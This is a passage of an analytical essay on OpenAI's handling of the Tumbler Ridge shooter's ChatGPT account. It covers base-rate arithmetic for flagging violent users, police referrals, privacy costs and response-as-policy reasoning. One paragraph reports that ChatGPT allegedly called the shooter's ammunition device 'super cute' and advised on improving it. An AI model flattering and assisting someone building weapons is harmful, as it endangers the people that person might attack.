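OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. OpenAI did not identify "credible and imminent planning", so it did not tell the police. Tumbler RidgeLines' *Would open communication from Open AI have helped prevent this tragedy?* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days and that employees urged the company to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). A police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) that the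 company contacted the RCMP only after the attack.

After the ban, she kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, later reported that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" and advised her on improving it. If that is accurate, ChatGPT was encouraging her in conversations that could have revealed the danger.

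By November 2026, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 lawsuits from victims' families, survivors, the school district and the province of British Columbia (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that two reviewers thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The province alleges that company leaders rejected such advice, though no court had tested its claims when it sued (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Its premier said 30of the lawsuits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

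The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, points to a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a therapist's for some users. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers chatbot conversations as it covers books and video games. On 18 November it asked the court to dismiss all the lawsuits.

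On 3 December the judge ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, with narrow redactions and a separate process for conversations about weapons and explosives. The logs could show what the reviewers saw and how ChatGPT responded, but they may not show whether its responses changed her mind.

British Columbia's lawsuit claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It might have, but nobody knows what the police would have found or done eight months before the attack. To judge OpenAI's decision not to call fairly, a court would also need to know how many other users wrote similar things in 2025 and hurt nobody. OpenAI's silence would be hard to defend if there were ten, but if there were 50,000, a rule that would have flagged the attacker would also have sent the police tens of thousands of reports about harmless people.

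### Screening a billion people

Marc Sageman, a terrorism researcher and former CIA officer, has long argued that attackers are too rare for screening to work. In *The Implication of Terrorism’s Extremely Low Base Rate*, Sageman (2021) estimates that about three people per 100 million in the West become "global neojihadis" each year. At such a low rate, any imperfect indicator will produce many false alarms. According to The Intercept (2017), he had argued in an earlier book that profiling Muslims would be ineffective even if the authorities took it to the extreme.

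The same problem applies to chatbots. Suppose one user in 3 million will attack this year, and a test catches 99% of attackers while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. The chance that a flagged person is an attacker is:

(0.99 × 1/3,000,000) ÷ (0.99 × 1/3,000,000 + 0.001 × 2,999,999/3,000,000) ≈ 1/3,000

Among a billion users, the test would flag about 330 of the 333 attackers, along with a million innocent people. At Sageman's lower rate, there would be only 30 attackers, and about one in 33,000 flagged people would be an attacker.

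Real tests would do worse, because many attackers never mention their plans to a chatbot and so can't be caught by testing conversations. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per person is also very hard to achieve when a system checks every message. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, an AI model wrongly labelled about 0.03% of user messages as violent. At that rate, if errors were independent, someone who sent 1,000 messages in a year would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm.

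The reply to Sageman is that a flag need not lead straight to the police. Human reviewers can first read the conversation and look for a specific plan or signs that the user keeps returning to it. The table uses invented success rates for each later step to show how much this could help.

| Step | Attackers kept | Others kept | Attackers remaining | Others remaining | Attackers among those flagged |
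|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | 99% | 0.1% | 330 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Human review | 90% | 1% | 297 | 10,000 | 1 in 35 |
| Specific or repeated plans | 60% | 2% | 178 | 200 | nearly 1 in 2 |

Nearly half of the final group would be attackers, which would easily justify a call to the police. But the process misses 155 of the original 333, mostly because they never describe a specific plan or return to it. The automated test flagged Van Rootselaar's account for human review, but OpenAI did not think it met the standard for credible and imminent planning. A looser standard would lead to reports about more people like her, but also about more people who would never hurt anyone.

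The table also assumes that errors at each step are independent, but a realistic violent story that the software flags by mistake may mislead a reviewer too. If reviewers kept 20% of the flagged people who would not attack, instead of 1%, the final group would contain 4,000 of them, and only about one person in 23 would be an attacker. Sageman's arithmetic is correct, but it is a stronger argument against acting on weak indicators alone than against a careful series of checks.

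Some of the "others" are also worth finding, because they may be planning to kill a relative or be in a crisis and need help. A system that is poor at predicting mass-casualty attacks might still prevent other harm.

### What companies report

OpenAI has loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported, and that OpenAI would refer Van Rootselaar's first account if it found the account today. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter, which she wrote 16 days after the attack. If the new criteria were in force before the attack, applying them to accounts OpenAI had already banned might have led it to report Van Rootselaar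 in time.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes training ChatGPT to distinguish real threats from fictional, historical or political talk of violence. Under further changes in October, ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, which could make imitation slightly harder, and will be able to end conversations with people who remain fixated on hurting someone. Users under 18 will also get less practical information about weapons, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

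OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company did not disclose how many involved threats to particular people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. That pace would produce about 800 referrals a year, or one per million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025. If those users attacked at the Western rate of one in 3 million a year, they would carry out about 270 attacks annually. Even if OpenAI reported every attacker, at least two-thirds of the referrals would concern something else.

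OpenAI's own examples fit that conclusion. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. In another, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. A count of referrals is therefore a poor measure of how many people attempt mass-casualty attacks.

Other companies have released less information. Anthropic made two police referrals within six weeks without having published a threshold for them, according to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026). One concerned a user who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive.

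OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. These reports could help with the demand side of the estimate if they included how many users described a specific plan to kill several people, how many continued to do so for a month, and what the police found. That would be the first large source of information on attempts that never reach the news. The reports would also need to state the criteria behind their totals, because a looser threshold would increase referrals even if users' behavior had not changed.

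Governments could also set the rules. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes urge Canada to cover consumer chatbots in its planned online harms law. A duty to report would need careful design, because a company penalized for missing an attacker but not for reporting a harmless person would have good reason to send the police the 10,000 cases left after human review in the example, rather than the final few hundred.

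### Privacy and unmonitored systems

If human reviewers spent ten minutes on each of a million flagged users, the work would occupy about 90 full-time staff for a year. A company with a billion users could easily pay for that, but strangers would read the private conversations of a million people, nearly all of them harmless. If the police instead spent ten hours on each case, they would need about 5,600 full-time officers for a year.

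OpenAI has confirmed that staff may read conversations involving threats to others and may refer extreme cases to the police, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. These conversations may have less legal protection than many users expect. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT.

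The Brazilian case shows how a referral can harm someone whom no court has convicted. The farmer spent 54 days in custody, and after his release he had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he wrote, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies matter to a defence because they could show whether he was answering leading questions.

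Knowing that staff may read conversations could also have a chilling effect, discouraging people from talking honestly. Someone with disturbing thoughts who would never act on them might avoid a conversation that could have led to help. People who do intend to attack might say less, or switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see what they write. Suppose 100 of the 333 attackers in the example would reveal their plans, but news of police referrals made half of them hide those plans or switch models. Those 50 people would no longer be detected, and the chatbot could not try to talk them out of attacking.

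Nobody knows how many people would react this way. Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI banned her, so at least some dangerous users don't move to a more private system even when they have good reason to. But the record wouldn't include anyone who moved successfully.

### One response for everyone who sends a message

A chatbot has to answer before anyone can investigate the user, and usually cannot check who they are. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, deals with this by treating each response as a policy. Claude should imagine all the people who might plausibly send the same message in the same context, and choose the response that would be best overall.

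Anthropic accepts that some requests are so risky that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are safe enough to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

Suppose a million people ask for the same piece of information, one of them is planning an attack, and the answer would raise that person's chance of killing 1,000 people by one percentage point. Answering everyone would cause ten deaths on average. Refusing would be right unless the information were extremely valuable to the other 999,999. If the million people had instead asked why some teenagers become school shooters, the answer would barely help an attacker, and refusing would fail many parents, teachers and students.

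The same reasoning can guide how a chatbot responds to violent feelings. Most people who write that they want to kill everyone at work are probably angry or joking, some are in distress, and very few have a plan. A reply that takes the statement seriously, refuses to endorse violence and asks what has happened would suit nearly all of them. Praising the statement might please someone who is only angry, but it could be disastrous if the person has a plan.

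Later messages change who is likely to be writing to Claude. Far fewer harmless people would name a date and a weapon than would send the first message, so a response that suited that message may no longer be right. Anthropic treats clear signs of harmful intent as a reason for Claude to refuse help it would otherwise give. It also tells Claude that other safeguards exist, so Claude does not have to treat every ambiguous question as the last chance to stop an attack.
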